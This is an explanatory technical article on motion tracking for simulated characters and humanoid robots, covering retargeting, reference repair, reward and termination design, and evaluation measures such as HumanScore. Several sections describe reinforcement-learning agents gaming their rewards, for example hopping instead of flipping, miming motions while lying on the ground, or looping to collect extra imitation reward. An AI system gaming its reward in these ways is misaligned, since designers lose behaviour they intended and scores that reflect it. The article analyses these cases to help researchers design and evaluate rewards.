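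For the clips that remain, Lee and colleagues use a retargeting method called PhySINK. It first reshapes a model of the human body to match the robot and then adds penalties to the search for joint angles. One penalty applies when a joint exceeds 98% of its permitted angle or speed. Two others concern each heel and toe:

floating and sinking: Σ c · height²

sliding: Σ c · horizontal speed

The factor c is the share of the heel or toe that should be touching the ground at that moment. It is zero while the foot is in the air, so the foot can move freely.

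The next table compares PhySINK with three other methods. The middle columns show the percentage of frames without each fault, with a tolerance of 1 cm for height and 10 cm per second for sliding. For each method, the last column shows how well policies tracked held-out motions after training on motion capture retargeted with that method.

| Method | Close to the person's pose | Not floating | Not sinking | Not sliding | Tracking success |
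|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse kinematics | 28% | 56% | 48% | 60% | 53% |
| GMR | 56% | 15% | 100% | 68% | 62% |
| Reshaped body, no penalties | 95% | 96% | 15% | 55% | 76% |
| PhySINK | 95% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 80% |

GMR shifts each whole motion up or down until its lowest point just touches the floor, so the feet never sink but usually float. The biggest improvement in tracking came with reshaping the body, which also brought the robot much closer to the person's pose. The penalties then removed nearly all the sinking but raised tracking success by only about 3 percentage points. Feet that sink a centimetre or two evidently harm tracking much less than a body 60 cm under the floor.

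### Using a simulated robot to repair the recording

*OmniTrack* (February 2026) uses the physics simulator to repair the references. It first trains a policy to track the raw references with full information about the simulation, including the robot's exact position and every contact. This policy has the same torque limits as the real robot. The simulated robot's recorded motion becomes the new reference, and a second policy learns to track it using only the robot's own sensors.

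In the raw references, parts of the robot passed through the floor or through each other 20% of the time in one collection and 68% in another. The repaired references had no such overlaps, and their joints were on average only 21 mm from their original positions in the first collection and 16 mm in the second.

The researchers then trained policies on both kinds of reference and tested them with random pushes. They measured all errors against the raw recordings.

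| Clips in training | Raw references | Repaired references |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% success, 40.9 mm error | 98.1% success, 38.2 mm error |
| 20 | 91.5%, 48.0 mm | 94.1%, 42.9 mm |
| 40 | 88.2%, 51.0 mm | 92.6%, 44.6 mm |

Policies trained on repaired references came closer to the raw recordings than policies trained on the raw recordings. *OmniTrack* attributes this to the robot being unable to tell from its own sensors which targets are impossible, so it pursues all of them and loses stability. The accuracy gain grew with the number of clips. The simulator also records which body parts touch the ground, and part of the gain may come from rewarding the second policy for reproducing those contacts.

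This kind of repair guarantees that the simulated robot can perform the motion, but the motion may no longer match the recording. If the first policy leaves out a small hop, the hop will be missing from the new reference too.

### Changing the training where the robot fails

A motion can also be possible but too hard to learn with the usual reward. *MimicX* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference fixed in its main experiment and revises the rest of the training after each round of tests. Its program runs the policy several times and finds the earliest failure and the body parts with the largest errors. It then gives those errors more weight in the reward and starts many practice episodes near the point of failure. It keeps a new policy only if that policy lasts at least as long as the old one in every test, without a clear increase in error.

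In a broad jump, for example, the robot failed after about 40 of 336 steps. The program started 45% of practice episodes within the first 82 steps and put more weight on the trunk's position and speed. After 500 further updates, the policy completed the jump in every selection test.

On twelve motions, this raised the completion rate to 91.7%, from 83.3% with continued training on the *BeyondMimic* reward. The difference was one motion, the broad jump. A control method that tried two reward settings fixed in advance, with the same amount of training, also reached 91.7%, so completing the jump did not require feedback from failures. The feedback did make the jump more accurate, with an average error of 5.6 cm instead of 8.0 cm, but the control method was more accurate on a side step, at 5.3 cm against 7.1 cm.

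In a separate kung fu experiment, Liu and colleagues used the tests between rounds to reject two proposed revisions. The revisions raised the training reward from 0.57 to 0.63 and 0.58, but the robot failed about 200 steps earlier. But more practice can't help with a physically impossible pose, so in that case the reference has to change.

### When a perfect copy misses the target

Peng and colleagues tested what imitation alone achieves when a movement has a purpose. One character had to throw a ball at a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away, using a recorded baseball pitch. Another had to hit a nearby target with its foot, using a recorded spinning kick. The position of the target varied between attempts. The full reward was

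r = 0.7 · imitation reward + 0.3 · task reward

where the task reward is 1 once the character has hit the target and otherwise rises as the ball or foot gets closer. They trained policies with the full reward and with each part alone, and tested each policy 100 times.

| Task | Imitation only | Both rewards | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the ball at the target | 5% | 75% | 93% |
| Kick the target | 19% | 99% | 55% |

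A recorded pitch always sends the ball to roughly the same place, so a character that only imitates it hits a moving target by luck. With the task reward added, the character learned to adjust its throw. The 93% in the last column is the highest score in that row, but it comes from the wrong behaviour, in which the character ran up to the target with the ball.

In the kicking task, the character did much worse without the recording. This is probably because an untrained character rarely gets its foot to a target about a metre off the ground, while the recorded kick already brings the foot close to that height. The recording therefore helped the character find a way to hit the target, as well as making the kick look right.

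The two weights determine how far the agent will depart from the recording. A character that copies the pitch perfectly but misses earns about 0.7 per step, while one that runs up to the target with the ball, moving nothing like the pitcher, earns only 0.3 once it has hit the target. Hitting the target adds at most 0.3 per step, which can make up for a drop of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, in the imitation reward. Swapping the weights would reverse the two characters' rewards, so running would earn more.

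Adding a task also lengthens training. Learning the pitch took 57 million steps, and learning to hit the target with it took 221 million. The clip can also conflict with the task. When Peng and colleagues combined a walk on flat ground with the task of climbing irregular stairs, Atlas learned to climb but moved awkwardly, and they suspect the clip was part of the cause. The combination worked well in another case, where a character with only a clip of walking straight ahead learned to follow the turns of a winding beam.

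### Following the plate and not the fingers

Lum and colleagues reward only the object's movement, so they don't have to compare a human hand with a very different robot hand. But the path of a plate doesn't show how to take hold of it, so they also use one hand pose from the video, taken ten frames before the object starts to move. They convert this pose to the robot's hand by matching a knuckle and then the fingertips. Each training episode starts from the converted pose, with small random changes. The conversion can be rough because the robot doesn't have to keep to the pose after it starts.

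The starting pose mattered a great deal in the simulated task of tipping a plate against a wall and putting it in a rack. Agents that started from a rest position, or with the right hand shape but 20 cm further away, did worst. Agents that started with an open hand 5 cm above the plate did slightly better but still failed to learn the task.

Lum and colleagues then tried rewarding the fingers as well:

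r = exp(−α · object error) + exp(−α · fingertip error)

Agents learned the task more slowly with this reward because they first worked on matching the fingers, which didn't always help move the plate. After full training, they were not substantially better than agents without the extra term. Another version replayed the person's converted hand motion and learned only corrections to it. It did much worse because the estimated hand poses were inaccurate.

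The successful robot also used its fingers differently from the person, who lifted the plate with the ring and little fingers before grasping it. The robot's much larger hand tipped the plate up with the ring finger and clamped it between the index and middle fingers. A fingertip reward penalises this grip even though it suits the robot better. The comparison covers one task with three training runs per method, so finger tracking might still be useful with better pose estimates or a more human-like hand.

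On a real robot, the method's learned policies had a success rate 55 percentage points higher across seven tasks than replaying the person's converted movements, even when the replay accounted for the object's starting position.

### Recovering one intended flight from several imperfect ones

Sometimes even the expert can't perform the movement properly. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) wanted a remote-controlled helicopter to fly aerobatics such as flips and loops. Their pilot was an expert, but no flight was perfect. Specifying an ideal path by hand was also difficult, because a helicopter had to be able to fly it.

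Averaging the flights moment by moment doesn't work, because the pilot's timing varies. Suppose two flights follow the same loop with a radius of 10 metres, but one is a quarter of a loop behind the other. Averaging their positions at each moment gives a loop with a radius of only 7.1 metres.

Coates and colleagues instead treat each flight as a noisy view of one hidden flight that the pilot intended. The hidden flight has to obey approximate helicopter physics:

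z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + β(t) + noise

Here z(t) contains the helicopter's state and the pilot's controls at time t, and f is a rough model of the physics. The slowly changing correction β(t) accounts for errors that this model makes consistently at that point in the manoeuvre. Moment j of recorded flight k is then

y_k(j) = z(τ) + δ_k(j) + noise

where τ is the matching moment of the intended flight. The term δ_k(j) is a slow drift in position, since even an expert finds it hard to keep a flipping helicopter in one place.

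The intended flight and the moments in each recording that match it are both unknown at first, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them. It holds the matching fixed while it estimates the intended flight and the size of each kind of noise, then uses dynamic time warping to match the recordings to that flight again. The researchers can also add the pilot's advice as if it were another measurement, such as that a flip should stay in one place or that a loop should lie in a vertical plane. They state how much to trust each piece of advice, because a real helicopter always moves somewhat during a flip, even when the pilot intends to keep it in place.

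The aligned flights also improve the physics model. To predict what the helicopter will do at a given moment of a manoeuvre, the researchers fit the model mainly to data recorded within a second or two of that moment in the other flights. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) reports that the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration had been wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity in some manoeuvres.

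In their later account, the pilot flies a manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep roughly the five best flights. They infer the intended flight from these and choose a reward that penalises deviation from it. The controller then calculates its commands from the improved physics model, without the millions of practice steps that a neural network policy needs. If the helicopter flies badly, they add the data from that flight to the model and try again. They could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

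The helicopter flew as well as the pilot and often better, and it was the first to perform loops and several other manoeuvres autonomously. Abbeel and colleagues found that many different reward functions worked, probably because the inferred path was very close to one the helicopter could fly. Paths specified by hand were often not this close to a flyable path.

The method recovers the intended flight when the pilot's errors differ from flight to flight. If each flight is typically 2 metres off in a random direction, a simple average of five aligned flights is off by about 2/√5, or 0.9 metres. But if the pilot also enters every loop 1 metre too low, the average stays 1 metre too low however many flights there are. The algorithm can't distinguish a mistake that all the flights share from something the pilot intended, so it includes the mistake in its estimate of the intended flight. The pilot's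 advice can correct such a mistake, but only if the pilot knows about it.

The pilot must also intend to fly the same path in every flight. If the pilot passed a tree on the left in half of the flights and on the right in the other half, the inferred path could run straight into the tree.

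## How do agents score well without doing what was shown?

Even when a recording is sound and the body can follow it, an agent may collect most of the tracking reward by doing something else. A perfect copy would earn the maximum tracking reward at every step, but agents rarely manage one, and the return also depends on other reward terms and on the rules for ending an episode. A different behaviour can therefore earn a higher return than the best copy the agent can achieve, and an agent that learns it is reward hacking. In other cases the demonstrated behaviour would earn more, but the agent is stuck in a *local optimum*, where every small change towards that behaviour lowers the return.

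To tell reward hacking from getting stuck, a designer can work out what the demonstrated behaviour would earn under the same reward and ending rules. If it would earn less than the agent's behaviour, the reward has to change, and a better learning algorithm would make the problem worse. If it would earn more, the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly and the agent needs help with exploration. By this test, the character that ran up to the target with its ball was hacking its reward, and so is an object that stops and starts to match held targets. The robot hand that kept trying to lift a flat plate was stuck, since putting the plate in the rack would have earned more.

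### The backflip that became a hop

Peng and colleagues tested two parts of *DeepMimic*'s training by removing them one at a time. *Reference state initialization* gives episodes random starting points, and *early termination* ends an episode after a fall. The table shows returns as a fraction of the highest possible return.

| Skill | Both parts | Always starting at the same state | No early termination |
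|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

In these tests, every episode started from the same state and a fall did not end it. Most of the figures come from a single training run, but Peng and colleagues saw the same behaviours when they repeated runs.

Without random starts, the character never learned to turn over in the air. It made a small hop backwards and stayed upright, which earned 92% of the return of the real flip.

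The reward weights help to explain this. The terms for joint pose and velocity have a combined weight of 0.75. If joint angles are measured relative to the neighbouring body part, a character can get all of that reward without leaving the ground, by bending and straightening its limbs in time with the flip. Only the terms for the hands, feet and centre of mass, with a combined weight of 0.25, depend on whether it turns over, and the character can still receive full reward from these before take-off and after landing. This is calculated from the published formula, not measured from the hopping character's rewards.

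By the test above, the hop is a local optimum because the flip earns more, but the weights still let the hop score well. An agent that hops would gain only 0.06 per step by learning to flip, and a failed attempt ends in a fall, after which the agent earns no more reward.

Random starts let the character practise the landing, and they also put it into valuable states that it can't yet reach by itself. It can then discover that being upside down at the right moment earns a high reward. Peng and colleagues describe this as a second channel, besides the reward, through which the agent gets information from the recording. The method requires the designer to be able to place the agent in any recorded state, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a physical robot.

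### Miming on the ground

Without early termination, some characters fell over and mimed the motion while lying on the ground. A fallen character's centre of mass might be 80 cm too low, which makes its centre-of-mass score exp(−10 × 0.8²) = 0.002. If its hands and feet are half a metre from their targets, the score for those is practically zero. But its joints can still match the recording's angles and velocities, which earns up to 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.75 per step under the published weights.

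The backflip policy's actual return of 0.379 is about half this limit. Pose and velocity scores of 0.5 each would give 0.375, and a pose score of 0.5 corresponds to twelve joints each being about 10° off. Errors of that size seem plausible when the floor obstructs the character's movement. Multiplying the four scores instead of adding them would reduce the return from miming to almost nothing.

Peng and colleagues call this behaviour a local optimum. That is right over a whole episode, since the flip earns twice as much, but discounting changes the answer for a character that has already fallen. The two recorded ways of getting up take 3.3 and 4 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.95 and thirty decisions a second, a reward 4 seconds away keeps only 0.2% of its weight. Miming indefinitely at 0.379 per step gives a return of 0.379/0.05, or 7.6. The flips after a 4-second get-up add only 0.03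 to the return, so getting up is better only if the movement itself earns about as much as miming. Miming can therefore be the best policy from the ground under the written reward, in which case a better algorithm would still keep the character there.

Early termination removes the reward for lying down. A character that earns 0.79 per step now loses about 16 in discounted reward if it falls. The rule also improves the training data, because without it most early data show characters struggling on the ground, and the network uses much of its capacity on those states.

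As a side effect, the character never practises getting up. Peng and colleagues trained separate policies for that, and their combined controller switches to one of them after a fall. The rule also needs exceptions, because a character learning to roll has to touch the ground with its torso.

### Ending the episode when the pose strays

A rule that detects falls doesn't prevent the hop, because the hopping character stays on its feet. Many trackers therefore also end the episode when the agent strays too far from its target. Kuang and colleagues do this in their tracking environments as soon as the object, the wrist or part of the hand leaves a tight band around the reference, so the policy has to follow the reference closely "to survive".

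Ending the episode when the character leaves a band around the reference turns a mild preference into nearly a hard limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.8 per step, the discounted future reward is 80. A single step with no reward loses 0.8, while leaving the band loses a hundred times as much. The rule also works where the kernel is flat and the reward gives no signal. For example, a hopping character would leave any reasonable band when the reference turned upside down.

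The limit also rules out useful detours. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that lets a human operator turn and shift objects within a robot hand's grip. They compared a policy that learned to track every frame with one that only had to reach occasional subgoals from the same recordings. Both policies then followed new motions in simulation, with the target advancing at every step. The table shows the average number of steps each policy lasted.

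| Object | Trained on subgoals | Trained on every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Cuboid | 379 | 116 |
| Hammer | 377 | 131 |
| Screwdriver | 373 | 89 |

Li and colleagues think that tracking every frame gave the policy too little freedom to discover workable ways of holding the object. The two policies also had different rewards, so the result can't be attributed to the termination rule alone.

Their own rule is more lenient. It counts the frames in which the hand or object is out of tolerance and ends the episode when the count exceeds 1.5 times the number of recorded frames between subgoals. If the next subgoal is 40 frames ahead, the hand can be off target for 60 frames.

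### Rewards that pay for staying alive or for ending early

An agent gets no more reward, positive or negative, once an episode ends, so it can sometimes score better by delaying or hastening the end than by doing the task. Suppose a robot arm gets 0.5 at every step until it touches a block, and the discount factor is 0.99. Touching the block after 20 steps brings a return of 9.1, while hovering next to it for 200 steps brings 43. If a clumsy humanoid instead gets −0.5 at every step, walking for 200 steps brings a return of −43, while falling over and ending the episode after 10 steps brings only −4.8.

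Most tracking rewards are positive, which biases agents toward longer episodes. This bias is useful for a dance of fixed length, since the dancer should stay on its feet until the end. It does harm when success ends the episode, because the agent can collect more reward by delaying success.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this bias in adversarial imitation, where GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. In their smallest example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

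An ideal discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a score of 0.5, because it makes up half of both agents' steps. The final step scores 2/3, because it makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the looping agent's. The step back scores 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the returns are:

expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.8

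looping agent: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.4

The loop earns about a third more reward than the demonstration, so following it is reward hacking. The expert's path would score higher only if the first step earned less than about 2% of what the last step earns.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent can score from the sign of the reward alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the agent got the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an always-positive reward failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 demonstrations.

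Another common reward, log D, has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so it can encourage agents to end the episode early. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. It is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the unskilled agent from the expert, so agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and let the discriminator score it too. If the expert's episodes end in success, that state earns a good reward, and the arm no longer loses reward by finishing. With this change, their agent quickly learned to reach the block from human demonstrations. Calculating the state's endless reward directly with the formula γ·r/(1 − γ) was much less stable in practice.

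Peng's MimicKit labels how each episode ended. It can penalize a failure and add a bonus for a success. If time runs out, it can add an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn, so that it doesn't treat a time limit like a fall.

### Easy subgoals and lingering

Subgoals can also let an agent score without doing much. In Li and colleagues' system, each subgoal is a set of fingertip positions and an object pose from a recording, which the hand has to hold for 5 to 15 frames before the next subgoal appears. If every subgoal gave the same reward, a hand that could manage only tiny movements would earn as much per subgoal as one that could turn a hammer round. So they multiply the reward by the number of recorded frames skipped plus 5. A subgoal one frame ahead has a factor of 6, and one 40 frames ahead has 45.

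The reward function also subtracts 0.1 at every step to keep the hand from lingering in stable positions that lead nowhere. This penalty is too small to do so by itself. A small dense reward gives up to 0.52 per step for finger positions alone, so a hand with perfectly placed fingers and an object just outside the tolerance would still gain 0.42 per step. But if the subgoal is 40 frames ahead, the episode ends after 60 frames out of tolerance, so lingering there adds at most about 25, while reaching the subgoal adds up to 440. These figures, calculated from the published constants, suggest that it is mainly the large subgoal reward and the frame limit that discourage lingering.

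The penalty may also give a clumsy hand a slight incentive to drop the object and end the episode, because the hand earns almost no dense reward and loses 0.1 at every step.

Li and colleagues present both measures as precautions and did not train without them, so it is unclear how often a hand would have exploited easy subgoals or lingered.

### Imitating only some of the clips

To let one policy use several recordings, Peng and colleagues tried a reward that compares the character with every clip and keeps the best score:

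r = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)

This worked for five clips of walking and turning. The character mostly matched the forward walk when its heading was constant and the turns when it had to change direction. When the clips showed very different motions, such as a sideflip and a front flip, the policy sometimes imitated only some of them.

The maximum gives no extra reward for variety. Policies trained on single clips scored 0.805 on the sideflip and 0.485 on the front flip, so a character that alternated between the two would score lower than one that only did sideflips. If the designer wanted both, dropping the harder front flip to score higher is a mild case of reward hacking.

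Peng and colleagues had two remedies. The first was the input that specifies which clip to perform, with a reward for matching only that clip, but a single network may fail to learn any skill well as the number of skills grows. The second was to train separate policies and choose between them according to their estimated returns. The controller could then keep repeating one skill, so they had to prevent it from picking the same skill twice in a row.

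### Simulator flaws and trembling

A policy can also do exactly what was shown, but only in the simulator. Lum and colleagues found that some of their failures on a real robot (they do not say how many) came from policies that relied on inaccurate simulated friction between the object and the table or other fixed surfaces. The fault lay in the simulator rather than the reward formula, since the simulated object did follow the demonstrated path. "Exploiting the simulator" is therefore a better label than "hacking" or "a local optimum".

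The usual fix is to vary friction, mass and other properties during training, so that an agent gains little by relying on any single set of wrong values. Li and colleagues also freeze three randomly chosen joints at their previous commands for up to ten steps at a time, because real motors lag and sometimes miss commands, unlike simulated ones, which respond in perfect unison. Policies trained without these freezes did much worse on all three real tasks in the comparison. Freezing joints makes learning harder, so they start with single-step freezes and gradually lengthen them.

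A tracking reward barely discourages trembling, or jitter. If all twelve joints of the *DeepMimic* humanoid shake by 1° in each direction, ten times a second, the pose score hardly changes and the velocity score falls to about 0.5. Velocity has a weight of only 0.1, so the character loses about 5% of its reward. On a real robot, such shaking could strain the motors. *BeyondMimic* penalizes jerky commands, which lowers the reward for shaking, but a penalty of this kind also lowers the reward for a fast punch.

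### When a reward can be hacked in principle

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the problem. Two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and values them equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but never reverses a ranking. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because the robot's reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the person prefers the two rooms.

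Their main theorem says that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is the sum, over situations and actions, of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it. The return therefore rises fastest in a fixed direction as these frequencies change. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the policy will raise one return and lower the other. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't help, because it still allows small changes.

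A tracking reward can be hackable even when it measures the same error as the reward the designer intends. Suppose one agent's hands and feet are always 10 cm from their targets, while another's are perfect half the time and 20 cm off the other half. With a kernel of exp(−4 × squared error), the steady agent scores 0.85 and the erratic one 0.76. With a coefficient of 400, the steady agent scores almost zero and the erratic one 0.5. A designer who cares about precision but trains with a coefficient of 4 therefore has a hackable reward, although both kernels fall steadily as the error grows.

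This also shows how demanding the definition is. Almost every reward anyone writes is hackable in this sense, but Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Whether hacking happens depends on whether training reaches the policies that the reward ranks wrongly. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking that policy before deploying it.

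*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty rewards in four environments by training agents on them and measuring the results with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred in five of the nine cases. In some, a fault that was harmless with a small network made the true reward drop sharply once the agent's network became large enough.

The faults were of three types, each with a counterpart in tracking. A reward can give the right features the wrong weights, as with the backflip. It can measure the wrong thing, such as joint angles when the designer cares about turning over. Or it can measure the right thing in too few places, such as only at the hands and feet.

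Stronger optimisation moves an agent that is hacking its reward further from what the designer wants, but it moves an agent stuck in a local optimum closer. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, random starts made exploration easier, and an agent that had only hopped learned to flip. If better training raises the reward but makes the behaviour worse, the reward is probably misspecified.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later proposed a definition of when a wrong ranking counts as hacking. It compares the trained policy with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when training on the written reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy has. For a tracker, the base policy could be a behaviour-cloned one. If that policy can't do a backflip either, the hop may not count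 as hacking, even though nobody asked for a hop. The classification depends on the choice of base policy, but the definition at least distinguishes disappointing results from harmful ones.

### Is a demonstration harder to exploit than a goal?

With a sparse reward for hitting a target, any method that hits it earns the full score. A dense tracking reward compares the body with the recording many times a second, so an agent that ignores the recording can't earn the full score. If the body can perform the clip, the demonstrated behaviour scores highest, which few sparse rewards can guarantee.

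A dense reward gives partial credit. The tracking reward gave the hopping character 0.730 and the fallen mime 0.379, while a sparse reward for completing a flip would have given both nothing. Partial credit helps an agent start learning, but it also lets the agent settle on a behavior that earns some reward without completing the task.

None of these experiments measured how often each type of reward gets exploited, so the comparison rests on individual cases. Those cases suggest that agents trained to match a demonstration fail mostly by getting stuck in local optima rather than by exploiting the reward. This is an improvement, because random starts and strict termination can often free a stuck agent without any change to the reward. The advantage shrinks when the agent's body can't follow the demonstration, or when a task reward, a maximum over clips or a badly chosen termination rule changes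 which behaviour earns the most reward.

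## Does a low tracking error show that the behaviour is right?

The character that hopped instead of flipping earned 92% of the return of a real backflip, and Peng and colleagues found the hop only by watching the motion. Researchers therefore use several other measures to evaluate trackers, but each can also make wrong behaviour look right.

### Four common measures

*Normalised return*, the score from 0 to 1 that Peng and colleagues use, is calculated from the training reward, so it can't reveal a flaw in that reward. A hop that barely lowers the reward in training barely lowers the test score too. A score of 1 may also be unattainable. In the ball-throwing task, it would require the ball to reach the target instantly, so their score of 0.675 there is not comparable with their 0.985 for walking.

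*Mean position error* is the average distance between points on the robot and the same points in the reference. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines it for T frames and B body parts as

error = (1 / (T·B)) · Σ ‖position − reference position‖

An average like this can hide one decisive failure. Suppose an evaluator averages the tracking error of 14 points on a robot over ten seconds, and one of those points, the hand, misses a cup because it is 30 cm off for half a second. The miss adds only about 1 mm to the average.

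The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts drift. MotionChallenge, a benchmark of 129,561 motions, measures error both at the robot's actual position in the room and after shifting the robot horizontally to line up its pelvis with the reference. Liu, Ma and colleagues report that on this benchmark the tracker ScaleBFM-M has a smaller error than SONIC after alignment (31 mm against 33 mm) but a much larger one before it (183 mm against 112 mm).

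Even the same abbreviation can refer to different measures. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) reports "MPJPE", short for mean per-joint position error, as a distance in millimetres, while the *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) reports it as an angle in radians.

*Velocity error* compares how fast the joints or body parts move. It rises sharply when a robot trembles, but it is zero for a robot that makes every movement perfectly but two metres from where it should be.

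*Success rate* is the share of attempts that stay within a set limit, which varies widely between papers. *Ada-BFM* (2026) uses one limit for the body and another for any object the robot handles. The last column of the table applies four published success rules to a robot that copies a walk perfectly, but 60 cm to the left.

| Source | An attempt fails if | Walk 60 cm to the left |
|---|---|---|
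| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | The height of the robot's root is more than 25 cm off | Succeeds |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | Any selected body part is more than 50 cm from its place in the room | Fails |
| *Ada-BFM* | Body parts are on average more than 50 cm from their places at any moment, or an object is more than 40 cm off | Fails |
| Huang and colleagues | Body parts are on average more than 1 m off at a keyframe | Succeeds |

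Under the height rule, even a robot that stood still while the performer walked across a level floor would succeed.

A high error doesn't prove that the behaviour is wrong, either. Peng notes that AMP, which has no timed targets, can reproduce the general behaviour in a clip despite its poor tracking scores.

### HumanTracker and human judgement

In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) tested how well the standard measures agree with the judgements of people who watch the robot. They recorded about 153 hours of motion from 24 professional performers, including dance teachers, fitness coaches and tennis coaches, and converted it to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The nearly 25,000 clips cover daily movement (89 hours), interaction (48), highly dynamic motion (11) and ground-level motion such as kneeling and rolling (5). They kept a tenth of the clips, about 2,500, for testing,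 while most earlier evaluations used a test set of 140 sequences.

Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics then compared 6,000 pairs of simulated recordings, most of them five seconds long. Each pair showed two of four trackers following the same reference. The annotators first checked whether either robot had lost its balance or failed to complete the motion. If neither had, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of stepping and overall naturalness, in that order. They could also call the two recordings similar or impossible to compare. None of these criteria directly measured how closely the robot matched the reference, so annotators could prefer a smooth but less accurate recording.

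Liu, Qi and colleagues mirrored the recordings to get 12,000 pairs and used most of them to train a network called HumanScore. For every frame, it receives 539 numbers that describe the reference, the robot's movement and its contact with the floor. It gives each five-second window a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

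A recording that leads another by 2 has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. Training raises the probability of the choices people made and brings the scores of similar recordings closer together. Converting each window's r to 100/(1 + exp(−r)) and averaging the results gives a final score from 0 to 100.

The final scores have no absolute meaning, because only differences in r affect training. Adding 1 to every r would fit the judgements equally well, but it would raise every final score and could reverse the order of two trackers with close scores.

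The next table shows how often each measure gave the better score to the recording the annotator preferred, on motions that were not in HumanScore's training data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% | 87.4 to 93.8% |
| Position error | 84.1% | 79.7 to 88.0% |
| Joint-velocity error | 84.0% | 79.8 to 87.9% |
| Joint-angle error | 80.5% | 76.0 to 84.8% |
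| Accuracy of foot contacts | 78.8% | 73.7 to 83.6% |
| Jerkiness | 72.3% | 67.5 to 76.9% |
| Joint acceleration | 69.3% | 64.2 to 74.1% |

The standard errors do fairly well, and HumanScore has a moderate lead of about 7 percentage points over the best of them. HumanScore was also trained on judgements by the same six people about the same four trackers, which gave it an advantage. A fairer comparison would be with a combination of the standard errors fitted to the same judgements, which Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest as a further test. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how often two people would agree and how much room for improvement remains.

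Ranking by HumanScore instead of joint-angle error changes the order of some trackers, but not drastically. GMT, the fourth tracker, came last on both measures in every family. The two measures gave the same order for daily movement, and the table shows the other three families.

| Family | Tracker | Clips completed | Joint-angle error (rad) | HumanScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly dynamic | Humanoid-GPT | 86.9% | 0.047 | 49.2 |
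| | SONIC | 82.1% | 0.118 | 41.0 |
| | TWIST2 | 39.9% | 0.112 | 16.9 |
| Interaction | Humanoid-GPT | 97.2% | 0.070 | 56.8 |
| | SONIC | 97.6% | 0.128 | 54.6 |
| | TWIST2 | 91.3% | 0.111 | 28.3 |
| Ground | Humanoid-GPT | 32.9% | 0.216 | 24.9 |
| | SONIC | 20.1% | 0.231 | 26.5 |
| | TWIST2 | 0.0% | 0.341 | 4.5 |

In the first two families, SONIC has a slightly larger joint-angle error than TWIST2 but a much higher HumanScore. An evaluator could have ranked them correctly without HumanScore, because SONIC also has higher completion rates. On ground motions, SONIC has a higher HumanScore than Humanoid-GPT, although it completes fewer clips and has a larger error. This is the only ranking that HumanScore alone reverses, and the reversal depends on a gap of 1.6 points over about 160 test clips.

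Humanoid-GPT's first place also calls for some caution, because several people worked on both it and HumanTracker. Liu, Ma and colleagues later left Humanoid-GPT out of their comparison because its released test program gives the policy the true tracking error of the pelvis, which ordinary sensors on a robot don't supply.

### Errors measured on the easier part

TWIST2's error on highly dynamic motions looks respectable partly because Liu, Qi and colleagues average it only over the part of each clip that the robot performs before it fails. If a robot falls three seconds into a clip, the average excludes a somersault in the fourth second. Araújo and colleagues also compute errors only up to the point of failure.

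TWIST2 stands out again in the *PLAT* experiment, in which robots had to reach keyframes on time:

| Policy | Keyframes reached on time | Keypoint error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 86.4% | 0.3460 | 0.1065 |
| SONIC | 78.9% | 0.4260 | 0.1231 |
| Tracker trained directly by reinforcement learning | 76.3% | 0.4160 | 0.1141 |
| TWIST2 | 49.5% | 0.3173 | 0.1291 |

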